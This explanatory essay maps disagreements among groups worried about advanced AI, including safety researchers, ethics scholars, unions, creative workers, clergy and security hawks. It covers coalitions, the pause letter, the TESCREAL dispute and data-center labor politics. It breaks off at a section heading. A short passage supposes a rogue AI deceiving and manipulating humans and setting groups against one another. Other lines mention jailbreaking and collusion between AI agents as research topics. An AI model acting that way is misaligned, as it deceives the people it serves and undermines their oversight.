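# Fault lines among the groups worried about advanced AI

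## The groups worried about advanced AI and the kinds of disagreement between them

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and the more powerful ones that companies are trying to build next. An NBC survey from early 2026 found that 26% of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46% a negative one. The people organizing around that discontent include computer scientists, nurses, actors, pastors and a retired admiral, and they do not form a single movement. According to *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, a spring 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, they often disagree about what the threat is and what to do about it. Most of the organizing and the reporting on it is American, though there are similar arguments in Britain and Germany.

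### Six groups

AI safety is the field concerned mainly with losing control of capable AI systems and with catastrophic misuse. People in the field most fear a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and they fear it most in the case of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) characterized the field by its focus on existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Two leading organizations are the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. The Center for AI Safety spent autumn 2026 collecting signatures for a global slowdown through international agreements on Team Human's campaign site, *#TeamHuman*. Effective altruism, a movement that tries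 to find the most effective ways to do good, has funded much of the field's work. The field has money and famous scientists but few grassroots activists. The largest AI safety protest in American history, in March 2026, drew about 200 people.

AI ethics is the field concerned mainly with injustice, bias and harm from AI systems in use and from the companies behind them. The AI Now Institute, one of the field's leading organizations, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the right question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. The report bases this argument on a decade of software in banking, hiring and criminal justice that gave power to whoever deployed it and left the people affected unable to contest the result.

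Labor unions have a mass membership that the researchers lack. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, represents 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), published by the Swedish labor-market outlet Arbetsvärlden, reported that ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections the federation's president, Liz Shuler, called AI the biggest threat to jobs in a very long time. Shuler also insists that unions are not trying to block AI, and Hsu (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, quoted her describing the movement as "anti-greed" instead. Besides layoffs, workers worry about how employers use AI to manage them. In a federation survey of 1,200 workers, 95% wanted people, not AI, to decide on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know whether their employer was using AI to monitor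 them.

Creative workers (actors, writers, musicians, artists) overlap with the unions. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the Writers Guild of America both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. But creative workers also have a grievance that most office workers don't, because companies trained AI on their work and the results now compete with them. The Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum* (2026) profiles newcomers such as Jack Gardner, a Boise bassist who started a local group with his wife because he was troubled by AI songs built on copyrighted music.

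Religious groups worry about what AI does to people and their relationships. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, began speaking at churches after hearing that an AI companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. Faith bodies such as the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association have joined wider campaigns, as have individual clergy. The Future of Life Institute lists the evangelical leader Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, among the signatories of its October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

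National-security hawks are officials and analysts who judge AI policy primarily by its effect on military and economic rivalry, above all with China. They differ from the other groups because many of them fear that the United States will have too little advanced AI and get it too late. A White House spokesperson expressed a similar view, describing American AI dominance as a matter of national security. President Trump has argued that regulation could cause the country to lose its lead, according to TechRadar's *Nothing has to be* (2026).

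| Group | First priority | Main party blamed | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | Keeping control of AI that outperforms people | Companies racing to build superintelligence | An international slowdown or ban |
| AI ethics scholars | Present injustice and concentrated corporate power | Big Tech | Firm legal limits on harmful uses, disclosure, worker organizing |
| Labor unions | Jobs, pay and surveillance at work | Employers and the tech lobby | Collective bargaining, human review of automated decisions, liability |
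| Creative workers | Control of their work, voice and likeness | AI developers that use creative work without permission | Consent and payment, through contracts and copyright law |
| Religious groups | Human dignity, family and relationships | Companies that sell substitutes for human company | Regulation, and no legal personhood for AI |
| National-security hawks | Staying ahead of China | China, and Americans who would slow American companies | Fast development at home with few restrictions |

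Every row of that table leaves out disagreements within the group. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some union leaders have embraced AI and met resistance from their own members. The German organization AlgorithmWatch works on the harms of current systems, like most ethics groups, but it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to letting speculation about superintelligence crowd out everything else. In the security group, Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under two presidents, signed the same call to prohibit superintelligence as the clergy.

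### Coalitions, wedge issues and side payments

A coalition is a set of groups that act together on a shared demand while keeping separate aims and organizations, and its members need not believe the same things. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, once dismissed existential risk from AI as a "ghost story", in a remark Häggström quotes. In March 2026 Whittaker nonetheless endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a joint statement of principles, alongside Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who takes that risk very seriously; Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* names both. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

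To stay together, such a group has to limit its demands. The safety advocates Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why they won't campaign against AI art or robotic weapons in *Keep the Coalition Large*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want people who like AI art to be able to help ban superintelligence.

An opponent could use AI art as a wedge issue, which is a question raised to divide allies who disagree about it. An opponent could also use a side payment, which is money, jobs or a favorable rule offered to one member of a coalition but not to the rest. For example, a developer might promise union wages to the electricians on its construction sites and offer nothing to the office workers whose jobs the finished data center might help to automate. The electricians would then have a good reason to leave the coalition, without anyone having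 changed their mind about AI.

### Facts, values, interests and identity

It helps to ask what a given quarrel is about, since allies can fall out over quite different things.

The groups may disagree about facts, above all about how capable AI will become. Safety researchers think capabilities are advancing fast enough to put human control in doubt. The AI Now Institute's summary of its 2026 piece *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* contrasts real safety concerns with "unsubstantiated extinction claims". At least part of this disagreement is about what machines will be able to do, and on that part someone will be proved wrong.

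The groups may disagree about values, meaning what matters most. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention, but that humans being replaced as the most intelligent beings on the planet is a more serious threat. The DAIR Institute (2023), a research group in AI ethics, published a statement that instead emphasized the workers, artists and migrants whom automated systems already harm. DAIR also doubts Hinton's forecast, so the disagreement is partly factual. But even if both sides agreed on a 5% chance of catastrophe, they could still disagree about how much present harm to leave unattended while working to reduce that chance.

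Other disagreements are about interests, meaning who gains or loses money and work. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asked its 900,000 members to press their elected officials to oppose any temporary ban on data center construction. Its members build data centers, and the union's position has very little to do with what they believe about superintelligence.

Some disagreements are about identity, or whom people are willing to stand beside. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could end humanity, went to a protest in Britain in February 2026 organized by the safety group Pause AI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. He accepted in principle that groups with deep differences should ally where they agree, but afterwards he complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to lend weight to. People on the other side feel uncomfortable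 too. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compared attending a conference on the risks of advanced AI to sitting through a church service for someone else's faith.

The kind of disagreement matters because different things settle each kind. Evidence can settle a dispute about facts, and compensation can settle one about interests. If the electricians had a guarantee of equally good work elsewhere, many of them might lose interest in defending data centers. An opponent can use the same method to pull them out of a coalition, so such offers are worth watching. Neither evidence nor compensation does much to settle disputes over values or identity. Test results can't determine how to weigh a present injustice against a possible extinction, and offering the DAIR Institute money to weigh them differently would be an insult. Allies who differ over values can at best look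 for a demand that serves both. Divisions over identity may soften when people work together. Bart Snyder, an Indiana farmer and self-described hard-core Republican who fought a data center near his home, counted the relationships he had built with people of other political views as the best thing to come of it. His experience is only one case, but it suggests one way those divisions could soften.

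Real disputes usually mix several kinds of disagreement, which makes even the factual ones hard to settle. Almost two-thirds of the speakers at one Michigan hearing on a data center raised water use, and it is the reason press accounts most often give for local opposition across the country. Yet data centers use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure, as Understanding AI pointed out. The argument continues even though water use is about as measurable as anything in this debate. Predictions about superintelligence are much harder to check. Evidence can also only settle a question between people who will accept it from each other, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, noted that the online debate had already begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" as the insults. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability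 of catastrophe.)

### Blocking and building

Groups that disagree in all four ways can still stop something together. In September 2025, hundreds of residents of Howell Township, Michigan, attended a planning meeting about a billion-dollar data center. Over a hundred spoke against it, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. One organizer described the opposition as ranging from goths with nose rings to grandmothers with walkers. Some feared for the water and others for the township's rural character, but they all wanted the same decision from the planning commission. In November the township imposed a six-month moratorium on data center development, and the project's backers later withdrew it. Across the country, more than 25 data center projects were canceled in 2025 after local opposition.

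Coalitions find it harder to agree on a new law or institution than on what to oppose. A proposal has to specify which systems it covers, who inspects them, who pays and what happens to the profits, and each of those choices can lose a member. The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* describes a "Pro-Human Assembly" of politicians and campaigners that the Future of Life Institute held in Washington in September 2026. The participants broadly shared an enemy but were far from agreeing on a bill. Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban AI systems too powerful for humans to control. Senator Bernie Sanders, his partner on that ban, also promoted a public fund that would distribute the wealth of AI companies and give the public a role in running them. Representative Lori Trahan asked for a small bipartisan step that would not stifle the industry.

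Organizers know this, and some get around it by saying what they want to stop and leaving the rest unspecified. Michaël Trazzi, who led the March 2026 protest in San Francisco, asked AI companies to commit to a pause if all their competitors did the same, but left out how a pause would work. That omission helped raise turnout to 200, from about 25 at earlier American protests. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took a similar approach. Their bill would ban data center construction until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation," but it leaves the content of that legislation for later.

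Blocking also has limits. After a developer withdrew a data center proposal in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north. And some demands that sound like blocking require a good deal of building. The plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed in July calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and safely. Verification would require inspectors, access to data centers and some agreement on what counts as cheating, and national-security hawks will have strong opinions about all three.

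These divisions would matter most if people ever had to resist a misaligned AI. Häggström observed that a rogue system without robots could still act on the world by deceiving and manipulating humans. Groups that already distrust one another would be easier to turn against each other. They would probably also be slower to respond, because members may need confidence that a coalition can succeed before they commit anything to it, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Coalition*.

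## AI safety researchers and AI ethics scholars

AI safety researchers and AI ethics scholars both study how AI goes wrong, and people in both fields want governments to restrain the companies that build it. But the two groups have quarreled in public since March 2023. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check compliance. Eventually, 31,810 people signed it.

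### The pause letter and the parrots

The letter's drafters cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to support their opening claim that AI with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks. This 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell is among the best-known works in AI ethics. Its title likens a language model to a parrot that strings words together by probability without understanding them.

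Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, objected to the campaign that cited it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have."

On March 31 the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, published a joint reply. Its four authors agreed with parts of the letter, such as its request for watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, and pointed out that they had proposed the same thing two years earlier. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" had overshadowed such proposals. They listed three existing harms that they thought the letter failed to address: the exploitation of workers and theft of data to make AI products, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration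 of power in a few hands. They also objected to the letter's language, arguing that calling a product a mind shifts blame from its builders to the product, and that calling its development a race makes decisions taken for profit look inevitable.

This was partly unfair, because the letter's drafters did ask whether machines should flood "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and they wanted independent audits, new regulators and liability for harm that AI causes. The complaint about workers and data was accurate, because the letter contains nothing about the people who filter a model's outputs or the artists whose work went into it. The critics' view that human-competitive AI was hype, which is still common on the labor left, is much harder to defend now that the models of 2026 are far beyond GPT-4. Their point about who should answer for the harm doesn't depend on that view.

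In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and chief executives of AI companies signed it, which did not reassure people who already suspected that such warnings served the companies' interests. The editors of *Nature* soon published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday, and *Big bang, low bar* responded to it in 2024. A few people tried to reconcile the two sides. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth organization Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for three American policies to address both current and future harms. But in 2026 the AI Now Institute was still calling the extinction claims unsubstantiated.

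### The attack on safety's intellectual roots

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the argument from what safety researchers talk about to where their ideas come from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements popular in Silicon Valley. Transhumanists want technology to enhance human beings. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, whose community Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, try to reason and decide better. The other two groups are effective altruists and longtermists. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

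The two published their paper in 2024. According to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use words such as "safety" to evade accountability. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, they also argue, without relying on this history, that engineers can test a system with a specific application because they know what it is supposed to do, but can't properly test whether AGI is safe because nobody has defined what it is supposed to do.

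Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label "TESCREAL" describes something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay costs lives, but both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will greatly influence the future. Republicans and Democrats also share a background, which a visitor from the Middle Ages would need a name for, such as "liberal democracy". But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

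Torres argues that longtermists, because they count trillions of unborn people, will end up sacrificing the living for them. Brennan replies that most people who worry about AI expect it to arrive well before 2100, and that someone who fears extinction within thirty years doesn't need to count future generations to care about it. Brennan thinks the two sides disagree about how dangerous AI will be, which is a question of fact, and hardly at all about philosophy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports a related reply from people inside and outside the safety field, who say that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

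That reply seems right. An idea's origins may help explain whose suffering its holders overlook, and ethics scholars have reason to ask about that in a field they see as mostly affluent, highly educated white men. But those origins can't settle whether a powerful system would escape human control. The claim about testing is much stronger, and some safety researchers would readily endorse it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build a general AI that won't wipe out humanity. Torres, according to Brennan, supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. The two could support the same ban, though they seem unlikely to campaign for it together.

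### The distraction argument

The most common complaint about safety researchers is that they distract people. It has three premises:

1. Attention, money and talent are scarce.
2. Talk of extinction takes them away from harms that are happening now.
3. AI companies gain from the switch.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the feared result "deferred justice", meaning that people whom AI already harms must wait for fairness until someone has dealt with a speculative future risk.

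Time for hearings in a legislature is clearly limited, but that doesn't determine which topics get less of it. An hour spent on extinction could replace an hour on biased hiring software or an hour on farm subsidies. Alarm about one danger of a technology might even make people more curious about its other dangers. The argument therefore rests mostly on its middle premise, that attention to extinction displaces attention to harms like biased hiring, and this can be tested.

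In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on members of the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and study 3 recruited 4,800 Americans in June. One group saw five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

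Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome (studies 1 and 3), and how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be (studies 2 and 3). The table gives the change in these ratings among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted P-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the 69 hypotheses.

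| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
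| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted readers from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have dropped. Only the impact rating in study 2 did, with a p-value very close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and the drop did not recur in the larger study 3. People in study 3 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

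This is decent evidence that frightening people about extinction doesn't make them indifferent to bias or job losses, but it doesn't show how those fears affect funding or lawmaking. A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a foundation with a limited budget that funds a safety laboratory has less money for other applicants. The experiments also didn't replace headlines about bias with headlines about extinction, which is how real news coverage would cause the distraction. And reading five headlines on one occasion can't show the effect of years of coverage.

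The evidence on money and policy is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, issued after months of headlines about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation made new grants that August to DAIR and to the Algorithmic Justice League, another ethics organization. But three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects close to extinction risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Roytburg and Miller think the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 largely neglected bias too. Nobody knows what the funders and the summit's organizers would have done if the pause letter had never appeared, so cases like these can't settle the matter.

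Another claim is that companies gain from warnings about advanced AI. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats ChatGPT as brilliant marketing for the idea that much bigger advances were imminent. It also describes how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. But this is evidence that companies gain from promises, not from warnings. A warning that a company's product may be powerful enough to kill people might impress an investor, but it might also persuade a legislature to ban the product. Companies would benefit if the public concluded that only they could be trusted with the technology, but complying with the 2023 letter, which asked them to stop for six months, would have hurt them. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove that it's false.

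The distraction argument is therefore weakest when applied to public opinion and most plausible when applied to a particular budget or agenda, where someone has to choose. Critics who use it there should be able to show what received less money or attention as a result.

### Turning justice into engineering

Safety researchers complain about ethics scholars as well. Some say that working on biased algorithms while ignoring uncontrollable AI is like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They also resent ridicule in place of argument. Bristow and colleagues collected several examples, including the description of language models as "spicy autocorrect".

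Roytburg and Miller describe a more practical objection, which they call the scoping argument. To make a model more just, an engineer needs to know what to change in its data, structure or training. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" doesn't contain that information, however good the reasons for it. A safety researcher can at least say that a model should resist a certain kind of attack, and then measure how often it does.

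There is some truth in the criticism that ethics scholars set goals too vague for engineers to work on, but they have also produced tools engineers can use, including mathematical definitions of fairness, tests for bias, auditing procedures and methods for collecting less personal data. Many of their other demands were never meant for engineers. For example, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, which a company could obey without a formula for justice. Safety researchers' goal of AI "aligned with human values" is not much clearer. Bristow and colleagues list some of the questions it leaves open, such as whether the system should follow people's goals, their interests or the preferences they express, and what it should do when people disagree. Gebru and Torres's point about testing is similar to the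 criticism of ethics scholars, since each side thinks the other has set a goal that nobody could check.

### Counting who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure how far apart the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI's risks. They kept the 6,442 papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its number of keywords from both lists. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between was mixed. They scored each researcher the same way, using all of that person's papers together.

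Next they drew a network of the 4,564 researchers who had at least two papers, with a line between any two who had written one together. Homophily is the share of those lines that join people with the same label. It came to 83.1%. (With two camps of equal size and partners chosen at random, it would be about half.)

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics scholars. Their abstract attributes over 85% of these links to 5% of papers, but the underlying figures rank researchers, not papers. The best-connected 5% of researchers lie on 88.1% of the chains. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same people, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having many co-authors, and doesn't show that ties between the two fields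 are especially fragile.

Ethics scholars also appear slightly more cut off from one another than from safety researchers, a result that is odder than the paper makes clear. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics scholars can reach each other within five steps, compared with 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics scholar. With shuffled labels, the figure for these mixed pairs is 21.5%.

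The choice of keywords could distort these findings. "Explainability", "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, while "transparency" and "misinformation" are on the ethics list. A scholar who studies whether rejected loan applicants can understand the decision may well write "explainability" and be counted as a safety researcher. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled by hand, the keywords had false positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model then removed most of the irrelevant papers, but Roytburg and Miller still used the keywords to assign papers to camps. If the errors in assignment were random, they would mix the camps and make homophily look lower than it is.

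A different flaw pushes the number up. The labels come from the same papers that create the links. When two people write a paper with only safety keywords, it moves both toward the safety label and counts as a link within safety. A pure safety researcher and a pure ethics scholar can't be linked, since their joint paper would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics. So every link between the camps must involve someone with a mixed record. Such people make up 51% of the network, and Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some of them to a side.

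The published percentages fit this explanation. Of the links involving safety researchers, 73.5% stay within safety, and 68.2% of those involving ethics scholars stay within ethics. For every 100 links between the camps, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Links within a camp are therefore 83.1% of the total and links between camps are the rest, so none are left for a mixed category. A fairer test would label each researcher without counting the paper that links them to a coauthor.

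The two fields surely have separate circles of collaborators. But "schism", Roytburg and Miller's term, is a strong word for a network in which half the people have used both vocabularies, even if a single stray keyword is enough to make a record mixed. Co-authorship also leaves out ties between people who read and cite each other but never write a paper together.

### Shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers by source instead. The 1,770 ethics papers are the proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018, and the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier survey, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two researchers then went through all 3,550 titles and abstracts and marked which risks and remedies each paper dealt with.

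AI safety researchers and AI ethics scholars work on at least seven of the same problems. Both worry that nobody can explain a model's output, that developers misjudge what a system needs to do, and that benchmarks are inflated or measure the wrong thing. Both also study weak governance, secrecy about training data, and systems that fail when the world no longer resembles their training data. More recently, ethics scholars have joined safety researchers in studying malicious use, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Their reasons often differ. For example, ethics scholars mostly want explanations of a model's output so that someone can be held to account after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

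Other subjects belong almost entirely to one side. Ethics scholars study software that manages workers, the unequal effects of AI on the climate and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision, while safety researchers study collusion between AI agents and systems that improve themselves. Ethics scholars also often bring the people affected by a system into their research, which safety researchers almost never do.

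The language of AI safety and AI ethics papers has grown more alike over the years, mainly because the wording of safety papers has become more like that of ethics papers. This might reflect converging interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it might also reflect researchers using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

They distinguish four ways of handling the divide:

- **Radical confrontation** is an attempt to discredit the other side. The TESCREAL dispute often comes close to it.
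- **Disengagement** is a refusal to discuss the differences, often with an appeal to get on with the technical work.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence** looks friendlier. The two sides attend the same conference, sit on separate panels and never ask each other a hard question.
- **Critical bridging**, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, means working together on shared problems while stating openly what the two sides still disagree about.

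Their evidence that the two fields share problems is stronger than their evidence that bridging would work. They deliberately left out the fields' values and funding, and concede that either might matter more than the content of papers. They also accept that confrontation may sometimes be better, when a compromise would only shield a company from criticism.

A joint project on benchmarks wouldn't resolve the two groups' disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. Researchers who use the same tool to look inside a model can also disagree about whether it should have been built. The groups would still differ over values, too. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers tend to weigh the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics scholars give priority to people who are already badly off.

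### Safety researchers who build AI and those who want it stopped

That last question divides the safety field itself. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of safety research includes papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models in the world. It also includes papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want developers to stop building such models.

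Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would escape control and kill everyone. If so, it matters little which company builds it or how conscientious its staff are. Yudkowsky has supported an international treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it, even nuclear powers.

The Future of Life Institute has moved in the same direction. In 2023 it asked for a six-month pause. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 134,000 people have signed the 2025 call.

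Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants AI to develop more slowly, but he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Many AI company employees share at least part of his worry. Over 1,100 of them signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Some campaigners have tried to find a demand that insiders could accept, such as the conditional pause that Michaël Trazzi's protesters wanted.

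The two sides disagree mainly over whether research can make these systems controllable in time. People who think this is possible have a good reason to work at the AI companies, which have the most capable models. Researchers need access to a new model to look for deception in it or monitor its written reasoning. And if everyone who worried about extinction resigned, the companies would continue with staff who worried less.

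People who think research can't make superintelligence safe in time take a different view of safety jobs at AI companies. In their view, a safety team can still make today's products more reliable and the company more respectable, and both help pay for the next model. Critics use the word "safetywashing" for presenting good test results as if they were proof of safety. Money makes it harder to judge who is right, because people paid by an AI company have an obvious motive to believe their work is useful. Brennan points out that 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has consistently told them not to take harmful jobs. That advice doesn't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about whether safety work at an AI company is harmful.

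On whether AI companies should assess their own systems, people who want AI stopped have more in common with ethics scholars than with many of their own colleagues. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two of their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors wrote in 2023 that decisions about AI shouldn't be left to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money. An ethics scholar who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy and a safety researcher who thinks it would be fatal can both object when a company assesses itself.

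## Unions that build data centers and unions whose members could be replaced

Unions also have money at stake in the AI industry, and it divides them. Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers build the data centers that AI runs on, while nurses, drivers, teachers and office workers expect employers to use AI to monitor or replace them.

### Jobs on the building site

Data centers account for only 2.3% of American construction spending, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), but the work is concentrated in a few places. Dorsey Hager, a building trades official in Columbus, Ohio, told the Associated Press that data centers take up at least 40% of his members' hours. A spokesperson for the electricians' local in Washington, D.C., put the share there at 50% or more. An apprentice in a Columbus electricians' local put it at 60% in Labor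 Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026).

Data centers also need power plants, which has revived unions that had been shrinking. Boilermakers Local 154 in southwestern Pennsylvania recruited no apprentices for four years while the region's plants shut down. It now has a class of over 200 apprentices and needs more. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members, had record numbers of members and apprentices in 2025. Its president, Sean McGarvey, partly credits Biden-era subsidies for factories and the electricity grid.

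Pay has risen as well. A master electrician in Abilene, Texas, said that data centers pay at least triple what he can and that he knew of a company that had lost 42 workers in a day, according to a CNBC account repeated in Townhall's *Critics Said AI Data Centers Don't Create Enough Jobs* (2026). The work can be miserable, though. Andres Gutierrez, a union steward who worked 58-hour weeks on an Amazon site near Silicon Valley and couldn't wait to leave, told Labor Notes that the crew worked on top of each other and yelled about moving ladders.

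Data centers employ far fewer people once they open than during construction. The Michigan campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building will employ more than 2,500 tradespeople during construction, according to NABTU's announcement of its labor agreement there (2026). But Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns against data centers, counts only 23,000 permanent jobs in the whole industry (cited in Cawley 2026, *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*). The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, told the Washington Examiner that American data centers "supported" 4.7 million jobs in 2023.

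The industry's jobs figure is about 200 times the environmentalists', mostly because the two groups count different things. Estimates of jobs "supported" normally include jobs at suppliers, and often at the shops where all these workers spend their wages. Neither figure is much use to a construction worker, whose job ends when the building is finished and who mainly needs to know whether there will be another site. A town considering a tax break has more reason to ask who will still work at the data center in ten years.

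### Workers who expect to lose

National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, has made the most detailed complaint. In a fact sheet on the *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it objects to hospitals using AI for staffing, charting, remote patient monitoring and worker surveillance. It counts at least 15 hospital systems that use software from Palantir, a data analysis company, and argues that the purpose is to cut staffing and control nurses' work. Some of its contracts already bar hospitals from introducing technology that replaces nurses' clinical judgment.

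Robotaxis and driverless trucks are designed to do drivers' jobs. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want to keep these vehicles off the road unless a human safety operator is on board. Chris Urmson, who runs the driverless truck company Aurora, replies that trucking is very dangerous work, and his industry argues that more people will die if humans keep driving once the technology is safer. Bomey (2026) reports both positions in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*. If the companies are right about safety, the Teamsters' demand would protect jobs but put other people on the road at greater risk.

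The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) fears layoffs, heavier workloads and theft of its members' work. AFSCME, the main union of state and local government employees, wants to require public employers to bargain over any use of AI. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, is more interested in who gets the profits, and has pressed for a 32-hour week.

### The moratorium bill

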